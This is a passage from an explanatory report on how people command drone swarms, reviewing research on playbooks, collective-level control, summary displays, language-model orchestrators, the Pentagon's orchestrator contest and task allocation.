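A play can also fit the situation but contain a wrong default. Miller gives the example of an operator who orders an airborne drone to carry out "Airfield Denial." The play includes a takeoff, so the software has to recognize that this step is already complete. That mistake is easy to foresee, but others come from behavior outside the play. For example, many drones fly to a set point if they lose their control signal. Suppose a play posts one of these drones behind a ridge to watch a road. If the ridge blocks the signal, the drone leaves and the road goes unwatched, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

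Miller calls the unstated rules behind an order its "backplane." Football players don't need to be told not to shoot their opponents, because they share the rules of the game and of society. Software has only the background rules that engineers build into it. Miller proposes connecting these rules to the playbook, so that the operator gets a warning before starting a play that would run a drone down to its minimum fuel. But he doesn't expect this to remove every surprise, since people can misunderstand the background rules as well as the play.

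The third problem is the operator's memory. A play's short name saves time by leaving most of the order unsaid, but an operator who hasn't used the play for a month may forget that it includes, say, an automatic return to base. CCAST's display helps somewhat by lighting up the vehicles and areas on the model town that are involved in a step when the commander points at it in the mission plan, though the commander has to remember to check.

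Operators can also lose track of why they called a play. This came up in tests of IMPACT, an Air Force control station that lets one person defend a base with air, ground and surface vehicles. An IMPACT play works much like one in CCAST. If the operator calls for surveillance of a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on its travel time and fuel, another plots a route around no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

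*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports a test of IMPACT's Task Manager, a screen that lists an operator's jobs by priority and shows who is responsible for each. Twelve participants worked with a human teammate and twelve with an automated one. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the screen an average of 4.46 for how well it prioritized tasks and 4.42 for how clear it made the next steps.

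However, they also wanted a clearer link between each task and the plays they had called for it. They asked to see progress without opening a separate window, and to see at a glance how the work was divided. In response, the designers gave each task and its plays a shared color, added a progress bar and sorted tasks into columns by person. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the new version. The ratings measure how much people liked a task list, so they are weak evidence about how well plays work. The request for a clearer link is more informative, because an operator who can't tell which task a play belongs to may cancel the wrong play.

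### Mixing plays with manual control

A common answer to these problems is to let operators take manual control whenever a play doesn't suit the situation. The best evidence on this comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which a person directs a team of robots against an equal number of opponents. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with up to eight robots per operator, in which participants used plays, manual waypoints or both.

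In the first experiment, the playbook interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

One such comparison of the three types of control involved five men and four women aged 19 to 33. Each played 45 games, five for every combination of control type and opponent strategy. The three plays were circle offense, circle defense and patrol border. Players could see opposing robots only when these came within range of their own robots. After each game, they rated their workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) from 0 to 100.

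| Control available | Average game length | Average situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Plays only | 69.7 seconds | 70.6 |
| Manual only | 54.1 seconds | 82.0 |
| Both | 50.8 seconds | 70.8 |

Adding manual control to plays shortened the average game by 19 seconds, or 27 percent, which supports the claim that manual override recovers much of what people lose when they have only plays. But manual control alone gave most of the same gain. Players with both types of control finished only about three seconds sooner than those who steered by hand, a difference smaller than the standard error of either average.

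The type of control made no significant difference to how often people won. They won every game against an opponent that only defended, and 78 or 79 percent of games against each of the other two strategies. Game length is an imperfect measure of success because the averages include games that the participants lost.

People rated their awareness of the situation highest when they steered by hand. When they could use both manual steering and plays, they rated it no higher than with plays alone, even though they had the robots under manual control 53 percent of the time. Manual steering seems to have restored their speed but not their awareness. A swarm commander would need that awareness to notice that a play was going wrong and know when to step in.

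The third experiment is the most relevant to swarms. Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the operator's orders could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots but not with eight.

A computer model of the operator's work suggests a reason. The interface with the most options produced a high workload, especially with eight robots. The modelers had assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, so the model shows only that this explanation is consistent with the results. The explanation also fits a more general trade-off that Parasuraman et al. describe in *Adaptive Automation*. Letting software decide how much to automate makes its behavior harder to predict, but leaving that decision to the operator adds to the operator's work. They call the evidence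 for delegation preliminary and doubt that it settles what would happen under high workload and stress.

Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, were similarly cautious, although Parasuraman was on the team. They considered the playbook approach only partly validated, on a relatively simple task, and worried about the time operators lose switching between tasks. RoboFlag was also an easy test of memory, since operators had only three plays to remember.

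The benefit of flexible control can disappear at eight robots, so manual steering is unlikely to help a commander with a hundred. In CCAST, the commanders mostly corrected plays with other plays. At launch, for example, crowded vehicles often blocked one another. They usually got clear without help, but if a drone stayed stuck, the commander could call "Nudge," which made it climb a preset distance and plan a new route. "Stop" and "return to launch" were just as simple. These plays spared the commander from steering, but someone had to anticipate the problem and write the corrective play before the mission.

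## Steering the swarm as a single body

A commander can only call a play that someone has already written. With collective-level control, the commander instead changes a property of the whole group, such as its heading, shape or spread, without choosing what each drone does. The drones make the change by following local rules, as in emergent coordination, and the group's reaction to an order is often hard to predict.

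### From flocks to formations

Many of these rules derive from boids, a computer model of flocking that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird, or boid, reacts only to neighbors within a fixed distance. Three rules make it steer away from them (separation), match their average velocity (alignment) and steer toward their average position (cohesion).

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) represent the rules as three arrows. At every time step, the software multiplies each arrow by a weight and adds the results to the boid's velocity. If a boid's neighbors are on average 4 meters to its east, the cohesion arrow points east with a length of 4, and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the boid's eastward speed. A high cohesion weight produces a tight group like a school of fish, while a low one produces a looser group like a flock of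 birds.

Boids have no assigned places, so they can't hold a line or a wedge. A common rule for formations makes each drone correct its position relative to its neighbors:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ[(xⱼ − xᵢ) − (dⱼ − dᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the position of drone i, and dxᵢ/dt is its velocity. The drone's assigned place in the formation is dᵢ, measured from a shared reference point, so dⱼ − dᵢ is the intended gap between drones i and j. The weight aᵢⱼ is positive if drone i has the position of drone j and zero if it doesn't. The bracket is the error in one gap, and Σⱼ adds up the errors for all of drone i's neighbors.

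Suppose three drones should fly in a line 10 meters apart, so their assigned places are 0, 10 and 20 meters, but they are at 0, 7 and 20 meters. The middle drone exchanges position data with both of the others, which have no link to each other. The weight on each active link is 1 per second.

- Drone 1 has a velocity of (7 − 0) − (10 − 0) = −3, so it moves back at 3 meters per second.
- Drone 2 has a velocity of [(0 − 7) − (0 − 10)] + [(20 − 7) − (20 − 10)] = 6, so it moves forward at 6 meters per second.
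- Drone 3 has a velocity of (7 − 20) − (10 − 20) = −3, so it also moves back at 3 meters per second.

The drones slow down as the errors shrink, and they stop at −1, 9 and 19 meters, where both gaps are correct. The rule sets the group's shape but not its location, and the center of the group is still at 9 meters, where it started.

To move the formation, the commander can fly one drone and let the others follow. The others move only when there is an error to correct, so they always lag. If the commander flies drone 1 away from the group at a steady 2 meters per second, the gap behind it stretches toward 14 meters and the next gap toward 12. If the radios reach only 13 meters, drone 1 would lose its link, and the other two would stop 10 meters apart with no error left to correct. Their software wouldn't detect the loss unless it also checked for missing neighbors.

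### Four levers

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), describes four ways to control a swarm. One is to take over a single drone. Another is to switch the swarm's algorithm, for example from flocking to spreading out. This resembles calling a play, although no drone gets a special role. Switching needs only an occasional short message, so it suits poor radio links, but the operator has to pick the right algorithm and the right moment.

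An operator can also keep the algorithm and change its parameters. In one model of animal groups, each animal moves away from others that are very close, aligns with those a little farther off and approaches those farther still. Depending on the sizes of these three zones, the group may mill about, circle in a ring or travel in parallel. Changing a parameter can therefore have a large effect that the parameter's name doesn't suggest. When the survey came out, researchers had barely tested whether people could control a swarm this way during a mission.

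The operator can instead change the environment by placing beacons or other virtual objects that affect any drone nearby. These objects stay in place until someone removes them, and the operator doesn't need to know where the drones are. Operators in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) similarly used a tablet to mark hazardous areas that the robots had no information about.

In experiments that Kolling and colleagues summarize, operators steering through leader drones had better control when the other drones could recognize the leaders. When the drones' sensors were very inaccurate, it worked better for the leaders to blend in and influence only the average speed and heading of their neighbors.

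A leader can also push a group instead of pulling it. In an experiment by Yadav and colleagues, participants in virtual reality used a robot "sheepdog" to herd 25 boids into a pen in 90-second trials. They either piloted the sheepdog with a joystick or gave it commands such as "flank left" and "drive." For "drive," the software finds the flock's center and greatest radius, then places the sheepdog some clearance beyond that radius on the side opposite the pen.

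Participants performed better and reported a lower workload with the commands than with the joystick. A "stop" command stopped only the sheepdog and not necessarily the swarm, since boids near the sheepdog could keep moving away.

### Algorithm switching against beacons

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two of the control methods. Their 32 participants each ran seven five-minute missions with simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. Objects appeared at random on a map, and the robots had to get close to collect information from them before it decayed. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and switched its algorithm. Others placed beacons that switched the algorithm of any robot within range. Both methods offered the same seven behaviors, such as spreading out, gathering or moving in one direction.

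In missions with 100 robots, people who switched algorithms scored 779 on average and people who used beacons scored 627. A swarm without an operator scored 847, even though its robots only moved at random and approached any object they detected. On the maps with obstacles, people who switched algorithms averaged 719, slightly more than the 695 of the swarm without an operator, and people who used beacons averaged 590.

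The next table shows the share of available information that 100 robots collected. "No orders" means the robots moved at random and didn't approach objects. In the last column, the robots spread out by repelling one another and called neighbors over to the objects they found.

| Map | Switching | Beacons | No orders | Best algorithm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
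| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 51% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| Both kinds of obstacle, no map given | 37% | 34% | 35% | 61% |

The algorithm in the last column had the highest score on three of the five maps. A similar algorithm did slightly better on the map with two rooms (53 percent) and the map with corridors and rooms (42 percent). On open ground, swarms did worse under human control than with no orders. On the three most complex maps, people did about as well as random motion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the programmers knew the exact task, while the participants had only general-purpose behaviors. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) takes the results as a reason to give people more supervisory roles, since people adapted better than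 simple algorithms to complicated surroundings.

Beacons seem to have done worse because they gave operators less precise control. Each beacon order affected 30 robots on average, compared with 10 for a switching order, and people whose beacon orders affected more robots tended to score lower. A beacon also keeps switching robots that wander into its range after the operator has moved on to another task.

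Both methods became less effective as the swarm grew, even though Kolling and colleagues made the robots in larger swarms weaker so that every swarm had about the same total capability. According to the fitted trends, going from 50 to 200 robots lowered people's scores by about 120 points with switching and 220 with beacons. Scores did not decline significantly for the swarm that moved randomly and approached objects. Collective control therefore doesn't automatically remove the limit on how many drones one person can handle.

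### Drawing where the vehicles should go

Researchers in DARPA's OFFSET program tested a command that stays the same whatever the size of the swarm. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the operator draws on a map, using blue for areas to cover and green for areas to avoid. This is called density control because the operator specifies how much coverage each place should get, but not which vehicle provides it.

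The software turns the drawing into a grid. If the operator has used both colors, blue squares have a value of 1, green squares 0 and blank squares 0.5. Every vehicle receives the whole grid and plans its own path, while a separate program steers the vehicle around obstacles. The vehicles share a summary of where they have been, and each tries to make the group's total time in every area proportional to the area's value. A blue area should therefore get twice as much time as a blank one of the same size.

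Each vehicle measures how far the group is from this goal with a mismatch score. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

E = Σₖ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)²

The software represents both the drawing and the vehicles' past positions as sums of wave patterns. φₖ is the strength of pattern k in the drawing, cₖ is its strength in the vehicles' past positions, and Λₖ weights broad patterns more heavily than fine ones. The score is zero when the coverage matches the drawing. Because cₖ is an average over all the vehicles, the target doesn't depend on how many there are.

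Meyer and colleagues gave the same drawing to simulated swarms of 10, 25 and 50 vehicles, and all three matched it after about 20 minutes. In a separate search, the larger swarms found more hidden markers. When a simulated electromagnetic pulse disabled all the vehicles in one blue area, some of the others moved there without a new order. The same command should in principle work for a hundred vehicles, but the researchers didn't have enough computing power to simulate hundreds.

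The field test, in December 2019, was much smaller. It began with four ground rovers, but hardware faults soon left only two, which adjusted their paths to cover for the other two. In another run, the researchers turned a high-value target into a hazard after the rovers had gathered around it. The rovers took about 40 seconds to move away, which would be a long time near a real hazard.

Coverage also continued when the network failed for long periods. This makes the swarm hard to disrupt, but vehicles that are out of contact keep following the old drawing after the operator changes it.

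Vehicles can still enter the green areas. Meyer and colleagues describe these as areas that vehicles must avoid, but the score only sets the desired time there to zero, so a vehicle can cut across one if the route reduces the overall mismatch. The edges are also blurry because the software uses ten wave patterns in each direction, which on a site a kilometer wide can't represent details much smaller than 100 meters. A commander who has to keep vehicles away from a single building would also need a hard boundary.

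### Orders that come too early

Operators can steer a swarm better if they wait for the drones to respond to one order before sending a correction. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

The three-drone formation shows how waiting to send an order can help. Suppose the drones are 2 meters apart and have just been ordered to spread out to 10 meters, but the commander now wants 6. If the commander sends the new order at once, the drones have smaller errors to correct than under the 10-meter order, so they move more slowly and take about 4.4 seconds to bring the line within 10 centimeters of the correct 12-meter length. If the commander waits 0.7 seconds, the new order arrives as the gaps reach 6 meters, and the drones can stop there if we ignore momentum. If the commander waits until the drones have settled at 10 meters, they have to move back in. The best moment to send the order is between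 these two extremes, and it isn't obvious from watching the drones.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems that includes the formation rule. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send an order.

Frequent orders can break a swarm apart. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots to hidden targets. Each robot misjudged the ordered direction by a different amount, then corrected itself by averaging its heading with its neighbors' every two seconds. Every new order brought back the errors, and robots that hadn't yet agreed on a direction could drift out of contact. A scattered swarm had more trouble finding targets, because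 at least six robots had to detect a target at the same time for it to count.

Each participant worked without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. Connectivity in the table is zero if the swarm has split and higher if its robots have more links.

| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity | Targets found, out of 40 |
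|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait, and the swarm held together better. But people also found fewer targets, so waiting didn't help enough to make up for seeing everything late. With the predictive display, the number of targets they found did not differ significantly from the number found without a delay.

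Kolling and colleagues say in their survey that this experiment showed that people who gave frequent commands performed worse. The published results link frequent commands only to a less connected swarm, not to finding fewer targets. Participants also found about the same number of targets whether they usually told the robots to close up after an order or left them to agree on a heading.

People can learn to time their orders better. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants came close to the best moment with practice, and that displaying the values the robots were trying to agree on helped. However, Li, Nam and colleagues note in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people almost always act too early.

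People may not use automated help even when they have it. Li and colleagues asked 21 participants to plan a series of algorithm switches that would take ten simulated robots past obstacles. Eleven could enter how long each step should last and have software choose the best behaviors. They used this aid for only a quarter of their plans, and their routes were not significantly shorter than those of the other ten. The aid took up to 8 seconds to produce a result, and it sometimes left the robots close to the goal but behind an obstacle.

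Waiting is also a poor choice when a mistake could kill someone. If armed drones are heading for the wrong place, the commander can't let them settle before intervening. A stop order should therefore go straight to every drone and take effect without averaging among neighbors.

### What a summary display hides

A commander has to know the swarm's state to time an order well, but a hundred moving icons are hard to follow. Many displays therefore show only the swarm's center and spread. In one experiment covered by the survey, people who saw only the swarm's center and average direction did about as well as people who saw every robot. A summary also takes less data to send, which helps when radio capacity is scarce.

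However, very different swarms can have the same summary. If half the drones are 50 meters west of the center and half are 50 meters east, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 50 meters. An unbroken line of drones about 170 meters long has the same standard deviation. The display would look the same in both cases, although the first swarm has split and has no drones at its marked center.

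A single stray drone is even easier to miss. If 99 drones have a spread of 30 meters and one more is 200 meters from their center, the whole group's center moves by only 2 meters and its spread rises to 36 meters. A commander would probably take that for normal movement. The connectivity number that Walker and colleagues used would drop to zero whether the stray lost all its links or half the swarm broke away.

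Progress displays have a similar weakness. Operators in the OFFSET tests could watch the mismatch score fall and compare the drawing with a picture of where the vehicles had spent their time. Meyer and colleagues treat a score that levels off after falling as a sign that the swarm has finished. It could also level off because a locked gate keeps the vehicles out of one area. Operators would see the gap in coverage in the picture, but they could not explain it from the score alone.

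People can't watch every drone in a swarm, so showing them all doesn't solve the problem. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 colored drones flocking under the boids rules. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its color. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. After the swarm shrank slightly, their workload tended to stay higher than usual for a swarm of that size, as if they hadn't fully recovered from the larger one.

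Software could often flag a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, so the task measures attention more than readiness for a real failure. They also note that heatmaps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to inspect individual drones to diagnose faults. A sensible display would combine a summary with automatic alerts when drones stray or the swarm splits, and let the operator inspect individual drones in any part of the swarm.

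Other recent experiments give the operator a view from inside the swarm or make the swarm feel like part of the operator's body. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), participants moved their bodies to fly a group through seven gates, seeing only the view from within the swarm. The researchers scattered stars across the gate openings so that participants had to control the group's width as well as its path. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), participants moved a swarm as a fluid extension of the hand. Compared with another controller, this lowered their workload and strengthened their feeling of causing the swarm's movements on one task, but their workload was about the same on an obstacle-avoidance task. A strong feeling of control could mislead operators if some drones had stopped responding.

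*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on using swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends partly on how the display shows uncertainty. With a swarm, much of the uncertainty is about drones that have stopped reporting. If the software leaves them out when it calculates the swarm's center and spread, the swarm looks tidier just as the commander is losing part of it. The display should keep these drones on the map at their last known positions, with the time of each one's last report.

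## Giving a swarm orders in plain language

To call a play or draw a coverage map, a commander has to learn the software's vocabulary. An orchestrator is software that instead accepts ordinary language and turns the commander's stated intent into commands for a mixed fleet of vehicles. It usually does this with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Suppose a commander says, "Search the coast, stay off the radio, keep away from the harbor, report in ten minutes." The order goes through six steps:

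1. Speech recognition turns the commander's voice into text.
2. A language model works out what the text means.
3. The model writes the order as a structured plan, with set fields for places, times and limits.
4. A separate program checks the plan.
5. The system reads the plan back to the commander, who approves or corrects it.
6. Planning software turns the approved plan into commands for each vehicle.

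### From words to a plan

A condition can disappear at the first step. If gunfire drowns out "keep away from," the remaining text could read as an order to search both the coast and the harbor.

Even a perfect transcript of this order is ambiguous. "Report in ten minutes" might mean a single report ten minutes from now or a finished search by then. It also conflicts with "stay off the radio," unless the drones may break silence once or one of them flies back with the results. Under strict silence, the drones also couldn't divide the coast among themselves by radio, so the software would have to do that before takeoff. A human subordinate would probably ask about these points. Strachan warns in *Team Players*, an article on language interfaces for naval drones, that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions.

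The table shows one reasonable plan and some ways it could go wrong.

| Words in the order | Entry in the plan | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Search the coast | The shore from the lighthouse to the river mouth | The model invents coordinates or picks the wrong stretch |
| Stay off the radio | No transmissions before minute 10 | The drones stop reporting to the commander but keep messaging one another |
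| Keep away from the harbor | Stay at least 1 kilometer from the harbor wall | The model leaves the condition out |
| Report in ten minutes | One transmission at minute 10 | The drones wait until they have finished the search |

The format of the plan affects which errors are possible. In *SkySim* (2026), a drone simulator, the model gets every drone's position and an order such as "Form a triangle around the center," and must return only a list of target coordinates. If the list is malformed or the model takes too long, the drones hold the positions from the previous command. This format check catches a missing bracket but not a triangle in the wrong place. The parser in *CommandSwarm* (2026), which validates branching lists of robot actions, has the same limitation.

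A safer design lets the model only choose a play and fill in its settings, so it can't invent an action. The software can look up place names in a map database and ask the commander for a harbor's location if it finds no match.

Some designs interpret an order twice. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, a commercial orchestrator that receives orders in natural language and also uses it to pass tasks to the individual vehicles. If each interpretation preserved a condition in the order 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, the condition would remain intact through both about 90 percent of the time.

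### Checking the plan

Ordinary code can catch many of a language model's mistakes. If the coast is 12 kilometers long and a drone searches at 10 meters per second, one drone needs 20 minutes and four drones sharing the search need 5, so code can reject a one-drone plan when the time limit is under 20 minutes. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, notes that language models don't represent wind, energy use or collision avoidance precisely enough for flight. A plausible plan can also use a vehicle that lacks the right equipment, put steps in the wrong order or break an earlier commitment, according to *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

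In *PEACE* (2026), a separate safety layer checks every movement command before it reaches a drone's autopilot. If the command would take the drone across a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross, the layer blocks the command and reports the failure to the language model, which then makes a new plan. If the altitude is too high or too low, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted value. These checks work however badly the model has misread the order. But after an altitude correction, the drone flies at a height nobody ordered, so the system should tell the commander about the change.

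Other systems apply formal logic to the whole plan. LIMP, a system covered in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), translates instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, eventually or never happen. A crude translation of the coast order would be

G ¬harbor ∧ F coast ∧ F report

where G means "always," F "eventually," ¬ "not" and ∧ "and." A planner can produce behavior that provably satisfies this formula, as long as its map and its model of the vehicles are right. However, a drone that touches a single point on the coast satisfies "F coast." A report sent the next day satisfies "F report," because basic linear temporal logic has no clock. The radio condition is missing altogether. The resulting plan would be valid and quite different from what the commander meant.

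For this reason, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* treats a proof of correctness as applying only to the translated order, and recommends inspecting the translation too. *As You Wish* (2026), a system for planning farm missions, uses a parallel language-model agent to write the logic used to check the plan. This may catch a mistake in the plan, but two models can misread an ambiguous order in the same way.

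### Reading the plan back

Only the commander can confirm the intended meaning. The software should build the readback from the structured plan, because repeating the commander's words would expose a transcription error but not a mistake in translating those words into the plan. For the coast search, the readback might be: "Four drones will search from the lighthouse to the river mouth, staying 1 kilometer from the harbor. They will transmit nothing until 2:10 p.m., then send one report. You will not see their positions before then."

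Fixed templates are safer for the readback than a second language model, which could hide a mistake the commander needs to notice. Omissions are especially easy to miss, but a display can make them more visible by listing every type of limit, including empty ones, as in "Keep-out areas: none." Even so, a tired commander may approve a wrong readback.

The check can continue during the mission. In *UAVGENT* (2026), the language model stores a summary of the user's intent, repeatedly checks the drones' positions against that summary and corrects any mismatch. If the summary omits the harbor, though, the model will enforce the wrong plan. A model on the ground would also have no positions to compare during radio silence.

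### The Pentagon's contest

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest on January 13, 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards and gave companies until January 25 to apply. The contest runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one can't enter the next. Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and the sprints were to take about six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*.

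One sample order tells vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo." The exception makes the order harder to carry out, because the software has to keep monitoring for such a threat long after the commander has moved on to something else. NextGen Defense reported that the orchestrator must also work with existing vehicles and without cloud access.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." Taken literally, this is impossible during radio silence. The guidance to companies more realistically calls for an honest picture of communications and of the vehicles' autonomous behavior, "preventing false assumptions of control." During the coast search, a display would therefore have to show whether a recall order could still reach the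 drones.

What is known about the participants comes mainly from the press:

- SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.
- OpenAI took part through a partner, Applied Intuition. It limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded operating the swarm, integrating weapons and selecting targets.
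- Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported.
- Anthropic submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Several defense officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translating commands, with no control over how the drones behave. That boundary is hard to maintain, because translating "the coast" into a particular stretch of shore also determines where the drones go. In the contest's later phases, which include finding and engaging targets, a model that interprets "the trucks by the bridge" would help determine what the drones attack.

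On November 19, 2026, the Department announced that the program had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered how well operators could task, manage and understand different vehicles through the software. The Department named no companies in the announcement and promised to publish results when the contest was complete. So ten months after the launch, the public had no figures from the contest on how often an orchestrator misinterprets an order.

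### How language models perform

Nearly all the published figures come from simulations. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) used small models to control one drone, and the best combination of models completed 40 percent of missions. Some commands were valid but contained poor values, so the drone missed a target circle with a radius of half a meter. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), most models completed ordinary tasks such as takeoffs and surveys nearly every time. The researchers judged success by flight evidence, not by the model's own account.

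Swarms are harder to direct in plain language. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models direct ten simulated drones. Each model received a mission in plain language and attempted it ten times without human help, always from the same starting conditions. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Covering an area, with a planning tool | Star formation | Irrigation |
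|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

For the irrigation mission, the drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors. The model then had to turn on the water if average humidity was below 57 percent or the temperature was above 30 degrees Celsius. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90 percent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 percent. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended to make the opposite error. One line of ordinary code could apply this rule without error, which is a good reason to have a language model translate a condition once and let fixed software evaluate it from then on.

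Many other failures came at the end of a mission. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their positions over the area but then didn't land and disarm all of them. Iannoli and colleagues added guardrails, which are reminders that the software inserts if, for example, the model tries to end the mission while a drone is still in the air. They concluded that guardrails and planning tools make missions considerably more reliable.

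The success rates don't show how much the planning tool helped, because runs with and without it were judged by different standards. A run with the tool succeeded only if every drone reached its assigned place and finished safely, while a run without it needed just one drone to take off and land inside the area, with no collisions between drones. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20 percent with the tool to 100 percent without it, probably in part because the standard was much lower.

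These were models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), published in October, turned one instruction into a search by several drones and located the incident in 95.7 percent of 255 simulated missions. A mission could count as a success even if the drones broke a condition such as radio silence. The researchers have not yet tested how well people spot errors in the plans.

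The best evidence on checking comes from *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated accidents at a chemical plant with 40 robots, including 10 small drones and 4 uncrewed helicopters. Temporal logic set the order of tasks, such as rescuing casualties before fighting fires, a language model broke each task into steps, and an optimization program assigned the steps to robots. The system completed 96 percent of tasks, compared with 76 percent for the best rival system. When language models did all the planning, 44 percent of their errors were in assigning steps to robots and 40 percent in generating the steps.

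Removing the human check cut the average planning time from 15.2 to 2.5 seconds. But the plans' quality score, based on how closely they matched experts' plans, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The planning step's success rate stayed at 100 percent, so it did not reflect the drop in quality.

The operators also did much more than give a single spoken order. One operator made 140 inputs during an 11-minute simulation, or about one every five seconds. In a physical trial with eight robots on a miniature site, three operators made about 50 inputs in ten minutes.

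### Plain language or fixed menus

The main argument for plain language is that commanders already give orders this way. Speaking is faster than typing and leaves a soldier's hands and eyes free. An order can also include an exception that no menu designer thought of, such as the one about Line Bravo. That flexibility would have helped the CCAST commanders, who had no real way to change a mission plan once it was running.

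Plain language may not remove the need for training. In a study by Chen, Zhu and colleagues with 18 volunteers, non-specialists took 48 seconds to plan with the system and 101 seconds without it, but participants' success rate rose from 59 to 88 percent with more training. The three experts intervened more often than the others and produced better plans, presumably because they could recognize a bad one. An untrained soldier can easily give a spoken order but may not know what to look for in the readback.

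Fixed menus are more predictable because the same selection always produces the same instruction. In the Bologna experiments, a 70 percent success rate meant that the same sentence, from the same starting point, worked seven times and failed three times. Menus are also easier to test. With 20 plays and three settings per play, each with five options, there are 2,500 possible orders. Engineers can simulate all of them, but they can't simulate every sentence a commander might say. Replacing the language model would also require new tests, since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek made opposite mistakes with the same irrigation rule.

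A sensible compromise is to let the commander speak and have the software respond with a filled-in menu showing the play it has chosen, its settings and its limits, which the commander can correct by touch. Orders to stop or return should bypass the language model because it can be slow. In the chemical-plant simulation, generating the steps for a task took 18 seconds on average, and a drone flying at 15 meters per second covers 270 meters in that time.

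## Who decides which drone does what

Software usually has to work out which drone goes where, whether a commander speaks an order, calls a play or draws on a map. Engineers call this problem task allocation. Most methods combine a table of the time, energy or other resources each drone would use on each task with a rule for choosing assignments.

### A cost table and a rule

Suppose two drones have to survey two sites, one drone per site. The table shows their flight times in minutes.

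| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 |

Matching the closest drone and site first, though an obvious rule, can lengthen the total flight time. The shortest flight in the table is A's 4 minutes to site 1. If A goes there, B has to fly 9 minutes to site 2, for a total of 13 minutes. Sending A to site 2 and B to site 1 takes only 10. A commander who sees A pass up its nearest site on the map might take this for a fault, but A is the only drone that can reach site 2 quickly.

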